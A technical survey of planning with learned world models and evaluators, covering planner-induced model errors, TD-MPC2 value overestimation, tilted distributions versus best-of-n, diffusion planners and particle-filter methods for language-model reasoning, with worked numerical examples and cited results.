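In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared gradient search with CEM on 50 problems from PointMaze, a navigation task. They measured how much further from the goal each plan ended in the simulator than in the model. This gap grew as gradient search continued but stayed near zero for CEM. They suggest that gradient search moves more easily into states unlike the training data.

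CEM is less robust on other tasks. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed the planner's current plan after every round of search. On Wall, where an agent must go through a door between two rooms, CEM's plans solved 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted result kept improving. The table shows the share of problems that an earlier plan solved but the final plan did not.

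| World model and task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| LeWM, Reacher | 47% | not reported |
| LeWM, Cube | 16% | 17% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | 7% | 7% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 0% | not reported |

Agrawal and colleagues also used DINO-WM, so both studies found CEM reliable on PointMaze with this type of model. Their conclusions probably differ because of the tasks they chose.

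The percentages overstate the net damage from longer search. On Wall, 82% of problems had a successful plan at some point, but no single round solved more than 56%, which means many plans succeeded only briefly. The net loss from the best round to the last was 17 percentage points. But in all 61 Wall problems where Tian and colleagues could compare a failed final plan with an earlier successful one, the failed plan had the better predicted result.

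Predicted cost was barely better than chance at distinguishing failed plans from successful ones, and the distance from the predicted final state to the training data was slightly worse than chance. For the failed plans, the model had predicted a realistic future that the actions would not produce.

Tian and colleagues' repair checks whether a plan's actions match the predicted future. A small network estimates the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions differ from this estimate. CEM's final success rate on Wall rose from 39% to 76%. Part of the original problem was that some position labels in the data disagreed with the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%.

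Other remedies also restrict the search. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) regularized the search with a second network trained on the same trajectories as the world model. This improved both gradient-based and gradient-free planning. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) blocks gradients through the predicted states so that the optimizer can't exploit the model's sensitivity to small changes in those states.

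Gradient search can also be safe if it stays close to its starting point. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) starts with five action sequences from a trained policy and takes a single gradient step on each. It also penalizes disagreement among several value networks. This takes 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for MPPI. With models that came with a strong policy, it improved the average score by 20.5% over MPPI. But with TD-MPC2's weaker policy, it averaged 433 on one set of tasks, while MPPI averaged 657.

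### Why TD-MPC2 overrates its policy

TD-MPC2 has two policies. The planner chooses every action the robot takes. A neural network policy suggests some of the planner's candidates, and its actions also determine the targets for training the value function:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, a′), with a′ chosen by the network policy

Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and following the network policy afterwards, but the planner chooses the actions that produce the training data. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TD-M(PC)²* that this mismatch lets errors persist. Suppose the network policy favours an action in s′ with an estimated value of 120 and a true value of 40. When the robot reaches s′, the planner looks a few steps ahead, predicts that the action will go badly and picks another one worth 80. The training data then includes the result of the better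 action but not of the overrated one. The target for s still uses 120, so the error spreads to earlier states and the planner favours s′ more than it should. If the robot had followed the network policy, it would have taken the overrated action, and the result would have shown that the estimate was too high.

Lin and colleagues adapt a bound on how far the planner can fall short of the best possible return. Let ε_m be the largest error in the dynamics, ε_p the optimizer's shortfall and ε_V the largest error in the value of the network policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R and estimated values can go up to R/(1 − γ), the long-run bound simplifies to

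shortfall ≤ 2γR/(1 − γ)² · ε_m + ε_p/(1 − γ^H) + 2γ^H(1 + γ²)/((1 − γ^H)(1 − γ)²) · ε_V

The theorem assumes a correct reward function. With γ = 0.99 and H = 3, its bound allows a shortfall of 1.3 million for a value error of 1, although no return can exceed 100 when R = 1. The bound is therefore useful only for comparisons. Looking three steps ahead instead of one cuts the value term to a third and leaves the dynamics term unchanged. This suggests that longer plans are always better if the optimizer can handle them, but in Spieler and Behnke's tests longer plans sometimes did worse, possibly because the model was less accurate beyond the horizon used in training.

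Lin and colleagues also argue that the gap between the two policies grows during training, but their theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap. With the same γ and H, this limit can grow 66-fold per update, so a large gap is possible, but the theorem doesn't prove that one occurs.

The measurements are stronger evidence. Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average return over 100 episodes of following the network policy:

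| Task | Action dimensions | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, run | 61 | 2,159% |

Their fix leaves the planner alone and keeps the network policy close to it. The policy is trained to maximize

Q(s, a) − α · log π(a|s) + β · log μ(a|s)

where π is the network policy and μ is the planner's action distribution, stored with the data. The last term penalizes actions that the planner was unlikely to take, so the value function has to judge fewer actions it has no data on. This greatly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks. Average return on a set of humanoid tasks more than doubled, while the improvement on seven dog and simpler humanoid tasks was slight. On the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it, a policy that simply imitated the planner did nearly as well, so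 most of the benefit seems to come from staying close to the planner.

### Too high for one policy and too low for another

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, start from the same mismatch but seem to describe the opposite problem. They point out that TD-MPC2's value function estimates the value of a policy much weaker than the planner, so even a perfect estimate would be too low for a robot that will keep planning. Their method, BMPC, also trains the network policy to imitate the planner.

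Both can be true of the same number. If the network policy would earn 20 from some state, the planner would earn 100 and the estimate is 60, the estimate is 200% too high for the policy and 40% too low for the planner. The gap between the policies can be this large. On the humanoid running task, Spieler and Behnke measured an average return of 136 with TD-MPC2's planner and 8 with its network policy alone. A value function that was exactly right about the planner would then overstate the policy's return by 1,600%. (This is only a rough comparison with the 2,159% above, because these returns are undiscounted and come from separately trained models.)

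Spieler and Behnke also examined value estimates on a task in which a simulated dog runs:

| Value function | Compared with returns from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Lin and colleagues' procedure | Too high early in training, too low at the end |
| TD-MPC2, trained with MPPI | BMPC's policy | Too low, but fairly accurate for poor episodes |
| TD-MPC2, trained without planning | BMPC's policy | Much too low, and nearly the same for every episode |
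| BMPC | BMPC's policy | Slightly too high |

The underestimates in the second and third rows don't conflict with Lin and colleagues' results, because BMPC's policy is much stronger than the policies those value functions learned from. The first row does conflict, since the procedure was the same. But they did not report value errors for this task, so the overestimation may persist on some tasks and reverse on others.

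The second and third rows also suggest that planning with MPPI during training partly corrects value errors. Spieler and Behnke attribute this to MPPI's many random samples, which lead the robot to try actions its policy would not choose. This is plausible, but the experiment covers one task and does not isolate the effect of the random samples.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues indicates that performance depends mainly on the value function. On two difficult tasks, adding an imitation policy helped when it was used to train the value function, but not when it was used only to suggest candidates to the planner.

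### When acting corrects the evaluator

A frozen evaluator repeats the same scoring errors every time. If it scores ten exploits above the best sound plan, a planner that fully maximizes the score will always return the top exploit. An agent that keeps learning can try that plan, record the poor result and lower the plan's score. If each trial corrects one error, the agent will reach the sound plan on its eleventh attempt, provided that none of the first ten disables it.

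This correction works only if the agent executes the overrated plan and training uses the result to update the wrong estimate. TD-MPC2 can fail the first condition because its planner avoids the overrated actions. Correction also works better for overestimates than for underestimates, because an agent tends to try plans it overrates but may never try those it underrates unless its planner explores at random.

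Training a world model on more data from the planner does not always improve planning. Agrawal and colleagues executed plans from gradient search in a simulator, added the true outcomes to the training data and retrained the model. Gradient planning did not improve, apparently because the score remained about as rough a function of the actions. Training the model on states and actions altered slightly to maximize its prediction error smoothed the score, and gradient search then matched or beat the cross-entropy method (CEM) in a tenth of the time.

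Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, try to make better use of the planner's experience. Their system, PL-MPC, adds three changes to TD-M(PC)²:

- The value function learns from up to three observed rewards at a time instead of one, so real results reach earlier estimates sooner.
- The planner lowers the value of final states on which several value networks disagree.
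- The network policy imitates the planner's actions more strongly when they came from high-return episodes.

PL-MPC had a higher average return than TD-M(PC)² on eight of 13 humanoid tasks and a lower one on the other five. On the hardest balancing task, return rose from 98 to 387, but it varied greatly between training runs (± 255). On the running task, return fell from 852 to 658. Removing the multi-step rewards halved the return on the balancing task but slightly raised the average return on a hurdles task. Boyalakuntla and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the value function, so their results don't show whether the changes corrected its errors.

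### Design from a fixed dataset

In offline design optimization, no new data arrives during the search. Engineers might fit a performance model to measurements of several thousand designs, then look for the design with the highest predicted performance. They learn whether the prediction was right only after choosing a design. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) identifies poor coverage as the main difficulty, since the best designs may lie in regions where the dataset has few examples and the model is unreliable.

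The simplest method is gradient ascent on the predicted performance, but nothing in it keeps the search close to the training data. Conservative objective models, one of the baselines in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026), aim to learn a lower bound on performance, which reduces over-optimistic predictions for unfamiliar designs. Suppose the best measured wing scores 8, and the model predicts 12 for a very unusual one. If the conservative model lowers that prediction to 7, the optimizer keeps the measured wing. It would do the same if the unusual wing's true score were 12, and the mistake would go undetected.

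Another approach keeps the optimizer close to the training data. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures the distance from each candidate to its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data and rejects candidates beyond a fixed threshold. Distance worked poorly as a warning on Wall, but there it was measured from the state that the model predicted. For the wings it is measured from the design itself, so an error in the model's predictions can't make an unusual wing appear close to the training data. *Diversity-Driven Offline Multi-Objective Optimization via Nested Pareto Set Learning* (2026) describes a softer version, in which a second network estimates how unfamiliar a design is and weakens the optimizer's steps towards unfamiliar ones.

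Pessimism does more harm when an agent can collect new data. Lin and colleagues advise against conservative value learning for tasks that need exploration, because it lowers the value of untried actions and so makes the planner less likely to try them. With a fixed dataset, an optimistic error carries directly into the final design. An agent that can tolerate a failed attempt may do better to try the uncertain action and learn from the result.

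## Planning as inference: sampling plans in proportion to their score

Most of the planners described so far search for the highest score, and they get closer to it the longer they run. Planning as inference instead defines a probability distribution that favours high-scoring plans and then samples a plan from it.

### From Bayes' rule to the tilted distribution

Planning as inference samples a plan from a base distribution p, conditional on the plan succeeding. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sampling plan x is proportional to p(x) times the probability that x would succeed.

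This requires a rule for turning scores into probabilities of success. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, uses the exponential of the reward. With a temperature β, the likelihood of success is proportional to exp(s(x)/β), and Bayes' rule gives the tilted distribution:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x) · exp(s(x)/β)

Exponentials are convenient because the rewards for successive steps add up, so their exponentials multiply, as the probabilities of independent events do.

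If one plan scores d points more than another, tilting multiplies its odds relative to the other plan by exp(d/β). Suppose the base model proposes plan A 90% of the time and plan B 10% of the time, and B scores 2 points more. The planner returns B 23% of the time at β = 2, 45% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 0.5. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A temperature that works for one reward model may therefore be far too low for another.

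The same distribution is also the solution to an optimization problem. Developers who fine-tune language models often maximize the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. Write q* for the tilted distribution. Its definition implies that s(x) = β ln(q*(x)/p(x)) + β ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

E_q[s] − β · KL(q‖p) = β ln Z − β · KL(q‖q*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = q*, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. (*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar proof.) Therefore, no other distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher average proxy score.

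Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use this result to reinterpret fine-tuning. Without the KL penalty, the optimal model would write only the highest-scoring text, even if the scores were perfectly accurate. With the penalty, the base model acts as a prior and the score acts as evidence. The strength of the penalty determines how much the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares a weak penalty to treating the evidence as absolute truth.

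### A target that doesn't move

Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. The claim that planning as inference protects against over-optimization depends on this separation. Once developers fix β, more computation brings the planner closer to the target, and the average score levels off.

Best-of-n has no fixed target. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, show this by working out which temperature would give about the same scores as best-of-n. Suppose scores under the base distribution are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Tilting keeps the standard deviation the same and moves the mean to μ + σ²/β. The winner of n draws scores roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The two are equal when

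β ≈ σ/√(2 ln n)

Faria and Smith also include a correction for moderate n, which replaces a = √(2 ln n) with a − (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2a):

| n | β, simple formula | β, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47σ | 0.73σ |
| 100 | 0.33σ | 0.42σ |
| 1,000 | 0.27σ | 0.32σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19σ | 0.21σ |

Drawing more candidates is therefore like lowering the temperature. A planner that samples from the tilted distribution at β = 0.4σ has an average score 2.5 standard deviations above the base average, however much compute it uses. In tests of QAlign, a sampler built on this idea, accuracy kept improving with compute on problems where the accuracy of best-of-n eventually fell.

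The derivation assumes that scores are normally distributed. The reward models that Faria and Smith examined produced scores that looked like a mixture of two normal distributions, so they applied the formula to the wider one and counted only the draws expected to come from it. Even with normal scores, best-of-n and the tilted distribution match only in their typical score. The scores of best-of-n winners cluster more tightly as n grows, with a standard deviation of about 0.43σ at n = 100, while the tilted distribution keeps the full σ.

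### When the target itself favours exploits

A fixed target distribution protects the planner only if it gives exploits little probability. As the temperature β approaches 0, tilting becomes full maximization over the plans that the base model can produce. Even at higher temperatures, an exploit can dominate if its score is high enough.

Suppose ordinary scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one worthless plan has a base probability of one in a million. Tilting at β = 0.4 and best-of-100 give almost the same average score for the ordinary plans, but they treat the exploit very differently:

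| Exploit's score | Chance of returning it, tilted | Chance of returning it, best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 13% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 96% | 0.01% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 0.01% |

Best-of-100 can raise a plan's probability by at most a factor of 100, whereas tilting multiplies the exploit's odds by e^5, or about 148, for every two points added to its score.

A probability can't exceed 1, so exp(s/β) is a valid probability of success only if developers first shift the scores so that the highest is zero. If an exploit scores 20β above every honest plan, each honest plan then has a probability of success of at most e^−20, or about one in 485 million. By Bayes' rule, the exploit is therefore the most likely explanation for a report of success, unless it was extremely rare to begin with.

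The problem comes from the exponential likelihood, not from Bayes' rule. If "success" means scoring in the top 1% of the base distribution, the same reasoning produces a quantilizer, which has the same limit as best-of-100. Korbak and colleagues also mention a likelihood that is 1 for acceptable text and 0 for everything else.

When the tilted distribution favours an exploit, sampling from it more accurately makes the planner worse. Soft best-of-n with 100 draws approximates this distribution crudely and would return the exploit that scores 8 at most once in 10,000 runs. With billions of draws, it would return that exploit about 96% of the time. The true value of the chosen plans can therefore fall as compute grows, even if β is fixed.

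### Can a better temperature solve this?

Raising the temperature β makes exploits less likely, but it also weakens selection among good plans. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that sometimes no value of β gives a good compromise.

Their introductory example has a safe plan worth 0.5, which the base model proposes half the time. It also has two rare plans, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, which the base model proposes with probability 1 in 2,000 each. Everything else is worth 0. With 1,000 training comparisons, there is a substantial chance that neither rare plan appears in the data, and the evaluator may then score the worthless one as 1 and the valuable one as 0. At β = 0.072, the tilted distribution then returns the rare worthless plan about half the time, and the average true value is only 0.25. Raising the temperature to β = 0.145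 largely fixes this example, bringing the average to 0.47, but they use a more elaborate construction to rule out every β.

A simpler case shows why tuning can fail. Suppose the base model proposes a plan worth 0.50 in half of its draws and a plan worth 0.46 in nearly all the others. Both are scored correctly. In one draw in two million, it proposes a worthless plan that scores 1. The last column shows how much true value each planner loses compared with always returning the plan worth 0.50.

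| Planner | Chance of returning the exploit | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.00005% | 0.020 |
| Tilted, β = 0.03 | 93% | 0.467 |
| Tilted, β = 0.065 (the best β) | 0.14% | 0.015 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.0005% | 0.00004 |

The tilted distribution needs a temperature well below 0.04 to distinguish clearly between 0.50 and 0.46, but at such temperatures it mostly samples the exploit. Even the best temperature removes only about a quarter of the base model's loss. In the earlier regret bounds, the coverage coefficient for the better plan is 2 and the mean squared error is one in two million, so the optimal rate √(C · ε²) is 0.001. The best tilted distribution loses about 15 times as much.

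In later work on best-of-n, Huang and colleagues add that rejection sampling from the tilted distribution can take about exp(1/β) draws when scores range from 0 to 1, which is nearly 5 million at β = 0.065. Their chi-squared penalty avoids both problems.

Ranking can also be less safe than tilting. In the earlier example where the worst 1% of plans scored slightly higher than the rest, best-of-100 lowered the average true value to about 0.437. Tilting at β = 0.1 would leave it at about 0.499, the same as a random draw, because a tiny difference in score barely changes a plan's chance of being sampled. An error has to be large to do much harm under tilting, but even a small one can do harm under best-of-n if it changes the order of plans.

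### Returning the most probable plan

A planner that calculates the tilted distribution and returns its most probable plan loses the protection that sampling provides. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write any of a million plans, and one of them is an exploit that scores 3β above the others. Tilting makes the exploit about 20 times as likely, so a sampler returns it about 20 times in a million. But the exploit is now the most probable plan, so a planner that always picks the most probable plan returns it every time.

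Finding the most probable plan means maximizing s(x) + β ln p(x), which is the score with a penalty for unusual plans. The penalty does little to separate good long plans from exploits, because any particular long plan is very improbable. If the prior over actions is uniform and actions have predictable results, the penalty is the same for every plan of a given length. Levine points out that finding the most probable plan is then ordinary trajectory optimization.

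### Assuming good luck

Planning as inference has a separate flaw when chance affects the outcome, even if every score is correct. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of both actions and lucky events.

Suppose a planner chooses between a safe action worth 3 points and a lottery that pays 10 points with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. The lottery is worth 0.1 points on average. If the two actions are equally likely beforehand and β = 1, their weights after conditioning on success are

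safe: e³ ≈ 20.1

lottery: 0.01 · e¹⁰ + 0.99 · e⁰ ≈ 221.3

The planner therefore chooses the lottery 92% of the time. Under the updated distribution, a ticket wins more than 99% of the time. If a losing ticket scored −100 instead of 0, the lottery's average score would be −98.9, but the planner would still choose it 92% of the time because e^−100 adds practically nothing to the sum.

The calculation assumes that the planner can make a lucky outcome certain by accepting a penalty. For a 1% event, the penalty is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, or 4.6 points at β = 1. Subtracting this from the prize leaves 5.4 points, which is more than the 3 points for the safe action. Higher temperatures increase the penalty in points. At β = 10, the planner would choose the original lottery only 43% of the time.

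The same thing happens at every step of a longer plan. Exact conditioning values an action as

Q = r + β ln E[exp(V/β)]

where r is the immediate reward, V is the value of the next state and the expectation is over what might happen. One very good outcome can dominate this expression even if disaster is much more likely.

Levine's solution is to approximate the updated distribution using only distributions that keep the true probabilities of events. The planner can then change how likely it is to take each action, but not how the world responds. This is a form of variational inference, which looks for the closest match within a restricted family of distributions. The value of an action becomes

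Q = r + E[V]

and the planner still chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their prior times exp(Q/β). In the example, the weights are now e³ and e^0.1, so it chooses the lottery only 5% of the time. If losing costs 100 points, it almost never does. The correction requires accurate probabilities of events, and it doesn't protect against errors in the scores.

The flaw doesn't arise when a language model writes a solution and the evaluator scores the finished text, because no random event comes between the plan and its score. It matters for planners that generate predicted events along with actions.

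### Diffusion planners

Diffusion planners do this. During training, developers add random noise to recorded trajectories, and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a plan, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until it has produced a complete trajectory. The base distribution is therefore roughly the distribution of trajectories in the training data. *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (2025) describes Diffuser, an early diffusion planner that generates all the states and actions in a plan together.

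A second network estimates how good a trajectory is and steers the process towards high scores. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) gives the usual form of one step:

new trajectory ~ Normal(m + α · σ² · g, σ²)

Here m is the network's denoised estimate, σ² is the variance of the noise at that step, g is the gradient of the score, and α is the guidance strength. A larger α has much the same effect as a lower temperature.

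These steps only approximate the tilted distribution. Exact guidance at an intermediate step would follow the gradient of ln E[exp(s/β)], where the expectation is over all finished trajectories that could result from the current noisy one. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that existing approximations typically require compute-intensive gradients or many trial completions. The planner therefore has errors from both the approximation and the evaluator.

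Generating states and actions together creates two further problems. The planner may produce states that its actions wouldn't lead to, so *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* adds guidance from a learned model of how actions change states. The planner may also favour trajectories that depend on luck. If some recorded robots slipped on ice and others crossed safely with the same actions, steering towards high scores favours the trajectories without a slip, although their actions are no safer. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) guides its planner with estimates of the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average, so it can account for bad outcomes.

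Strong guidance can also push plans beyond the data. Suppose recorded walking speeds are normal with a mean of 1 metre per second and a standard deviation of 0.2. The evaluator has learned that each extra metre per second is worth 10 points, but the robot falls above 1.5 metres per second. Exact tilting raises the average speed by 0.4/β, with these results:

| Temperature β | Average speed (metres per second) | Chance of falling |
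|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.0 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 93% |

Real diffusion planners face the same trade-off. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026), a paper on planning advertising bids, describes guidance pulling plans towards high returns while the denoising network pulls them back towards familiar data. It treats some movement beyond the data as useful, since a planner trained on a narrow set of past bids may otherwise never find better ones. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) reports that the best guidance strength varies by task, depending on how far the goal lies from the planner's unguided route. It also finds that planners often get stuck on familiar trajectories, so even a good evaluator can have little effect when guidance is weak.

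The evidence for over-optimization is more direct for fine-tuned diffusion models than for planners steered by a score. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes it to unreliable gradients from reward models and to a training objective that concentrates on a few high-scoring outputs. Guidance also follows a learned evaluator's gradients, so there is some reason to expect over-optimization when guidance is strong, but this evidence doesn't show at what strength a planner's true returns would start to fall.

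*On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) warns that fine-tuning for high scores can exploit flaws in the evaluator or produce invalid molecules. The researchers penalized invalid molecules and tracked other measures of quality, such as diversity. But they treated the evaluator's score as the true value instead of running expensive laboratory tests, so a valid molecule that the evaluator scored too highly would have counted as a success.

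## Particle filters and Markov chains tested against search

Planning as inference needs a practical way to sample from its target distribution. Researchers have tested two sampling methods against best-of-n and beam search: particle filters, which select among partial solutions, and a Markov chain, which repeatedly revises a complete one.

### How a particle filter decides what to keep

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, apply particle filtering, an old method for tracking uncertain quantities, to language models:

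1. The model writes the first step of N solutions, called particles.
2. A process reward model scores each partial solution.
3. The planner draws N particles from the current N, with replacement, and favours high scores. It may copy a good particle several times and drop a poor one.
4. The model writes the next step of each particle, so copies start to differ, and the planner repeats the process until all the solutions are complete.

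An evaluator then scores the finished solutions, and the planner returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose four partial solutions score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A beam search that keeps two always discards the last two. If a filter draws four times in proportion to the scores, the third solution survives 59% of the time and the fourth 34%. The price is that the filter loses the top-scoring solution 13% of the time. (Puri and colleagues' formula exponentiates the weights before drawing, so their odds differ somewhat.)

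A dropped particle can't be recovered, as in beam search. The random draw gives a good branch a chance to survive one unlucky score, but it helps less if the evaluator keeps underrating that branch. If a branch always scores half the average, its expected number of copies halves in every round.

Repeated overrating also compounds, because Puri and colleagues' target distribution multiplies a solution's base probability by the score it receives at every step. If the evaluator gives one solution 0.9 at each of ten steps and an equally good one 0.8, the first becomes 3.2 times as likely as the second. Using only the final scores would make it 1.125 times as likely. Other versions of the filter avoid this by dividing each new score by the previous one, so the intermediate scores cancel out.

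### Results against best-of-n and beam search

The main experiments used three small Qwen models and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, with 32 solutions per problem. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with the number of problems solved on the 30-question AIME 2024 exam in brackets. DVTS splits a beam search into separate subtrees so that the whole search can't commit to the same branch.

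| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 54.4% (1) | 70.0% (3) | 79.6% (5) |
| Majority vote | 61.0% (2) | 79.6% (6) | 84.0% (4) |
| Best-of-n | 67.8% (1) | 81.8% (4) | 82.6% (5) |
| Beam search | 76.2% (5) | 83.0% (4) | 86.9% (7) |
| DVTS | 76.6% (4) | 82.8% (5) | 84.6% (6) |
| Particle filter | 79.3% (6) | 84.6% (7) | 87.7% (10) |

The filter came first in every column, but much of its lead over best-of-n comes from scoring solutions step by step, which beam search also does. With the first model, beam search beat best-of-n by 8.4 points on MATH500, and the filter added another 3.1. With the other two models, the filter beat beam search by 1.6 and 0.8 points, the latter a difference of four problems out of 500.

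Puri and colleagues also report that the filter scales 4 to 16 times better than search, based on a comparison with DVTS. To match the filter's accuracy with eight solutions, DVTS needed 32 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 128 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Ratios like these can make modest differences look large, because accuracy rises slowly with the budget. If each doubling adds one percentage point, a four-point lead equals 16 times the budget.

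The filter also did best on two other sets of questions, although the evaluator was trained mainly on maths. It scored 84.2% on chemistry problems, compared with 80.9% for best-of-n, and 70.3% on financial questions, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote. These accuracy figures don't show whether the filter discarded fewer good branches or selected fewer exploits than beam search.

### When the particles collapse

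In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the original particle filter, found that the filter can behave much like the greedy search it was meant to replace. After 1,000 tokens of partial solutions to 128 MATH500 problems, the process reward model overestimated the chance of a correct answer. The filter then narrowed to a few high-scoring particles before there was much evidence about which would succeed.

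The particles collapse when early scores differ by more than the evidence justifies. Inflating every score by the same amount would not cause this.

Chance alone can also reduce variety. If 32 particles have equal scores, drawing 32 times with replacement keeps about 20 of them on average. After around 60 rounds, all the particles typically descend from the same first step. Giannone and colleagues use systematic resampling, which draws more evenly and would keep all 32 in this case.

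Oren and colleagues describe the same problem in reinforcement learning planners that use particles to choose the next action. Once all remaining particles share the same first action, searching further ahead can't change the choice. In their experiments, the basic particle method got worse with deeper search. They improved it by keeping a value estimate for every first action, including those with no particles left, and by running separate searches on a shrinking set of actions.

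Giannone and colleagues' remedy, entropic annealing, makes the draw more random when a few particles dominate. It measures variety by the effective sample size, ESS = 1/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is particle i's probability of being drawn. The ESS is N when all the probabilities are equal and 1 when one particle has all of the probability. The planner divides the scores by a temperature before exponentiating them:

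temperature = (N/ESS) · (1 − t/T)

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. The rule applies only in the first half of a solution and only when the ESS is at most N/2. Within those limits the temperature is never below 1, so the rule can only flatten the probabilities.

Suppose one of eight particles scores 3 points more than the others, which are tied. An ordinary filter gives it 74% of the draws, and the effective sample size (ESS) is about 1.8. At the start of the solution, the temperature would be about 4.5, which would reduce that particle's share to 22%.

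The next table gives average accuracy on two AIME exams over budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles.

| Exam and model | Best-of-n | Beam search | Particle filter | With annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.2% | 8.4% | 9.0% | 11.2% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 21.0% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.6% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8% | 16.2% | 19.8% | 25.1% |

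Annealing helped in three of these four cases, and in three of four further cases with newer Qwen3 models. The ordinary filter beat beam search less consistently than in the original study. On a sample of 128 MATH500 problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.2% with the ordinary filter, 62.5% with beam search and 66.4% with annealing.

Long solutions may be especially hard for the ordinary filter because they involve more rounds of selection. With Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025, the filter scored 20.0% and best-of-n scored 13.3% when solutions could have up to 4,000 tokens. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, the filter scored 26.6%, below both best-of-n at 28.8% and the annealed version at 38.9%.

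Within the range Giannone and colleagues tested, annealing appears to help more at large budgets, although they write that it helps most at small ones. They report one set of averages weighted toward small budgets and another weighted toward large budgets. Annealing's advantage was greater in the second set for all eight combinations of model and exam. The advantage could still shrink beyond 32 particles.

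Giannone and colleagues also tried generating one extra step for each particle before the draw and using that step's score to adjust the particle's weight. This raised the Qwen3 averages by another 0.6 to 2.2 points. Snell and colleagues had found that a similar look-ahead made beam search worse at equal budgets. Here it seems to have been worth the extra computation, at least on AIME 2024, where it matched the annealed filter with a quarter to half as many particles. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that neither change corrects an evaluator that is consistently wrong.

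### Tests by other researchers in 2026

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, compared a particle filter with best-of-n on individual problems. They ran each method 100 times on every MATH500 problem, with 32 solutions per run. Both methods returned the solution with the highest score. The filter was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems, and results on AIME were similar. This is stronger evidence than a higher average, because an average can rise despite large losses on some problems. The study used the same process reward model as Puri and colleagues, so the results may depend on that evaluator.

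*Sampling for Quality* (2026) reports nine comparisons in which a reward-guided particle filter beat best-of-n by 0.04 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version with look-ahead did even better in all nine.

*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a particle method without a learned evaluator, weighting the particles by the language model's own confidence. At equal compute, the particle method averaged 57.5, compared with 55.5 for best-of-n and 54.2 for a majority vote. A chain that repeatedly rewrote random blocks of text averaged 53.9. Resampling can therefore help even without a separate evaluator to exploit.

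Theory gives only weak support for filters of this size. Golowich and colleagues prove that the distance between a filter's output and its target is at most

H · √(C · (D + 1)/N)

Distance here means the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. H is the number of steps, C is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any one step, and D measures the effect of errors in the intermediate scores. With perfect scores (D = 0), ten steps and C = 2, the bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 only with at least 20,000 particles. With 32 particles, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. The bound is pessimistic, but even with perfect scores, the standard filter can need a number of particles that grows at least as fast as √H.

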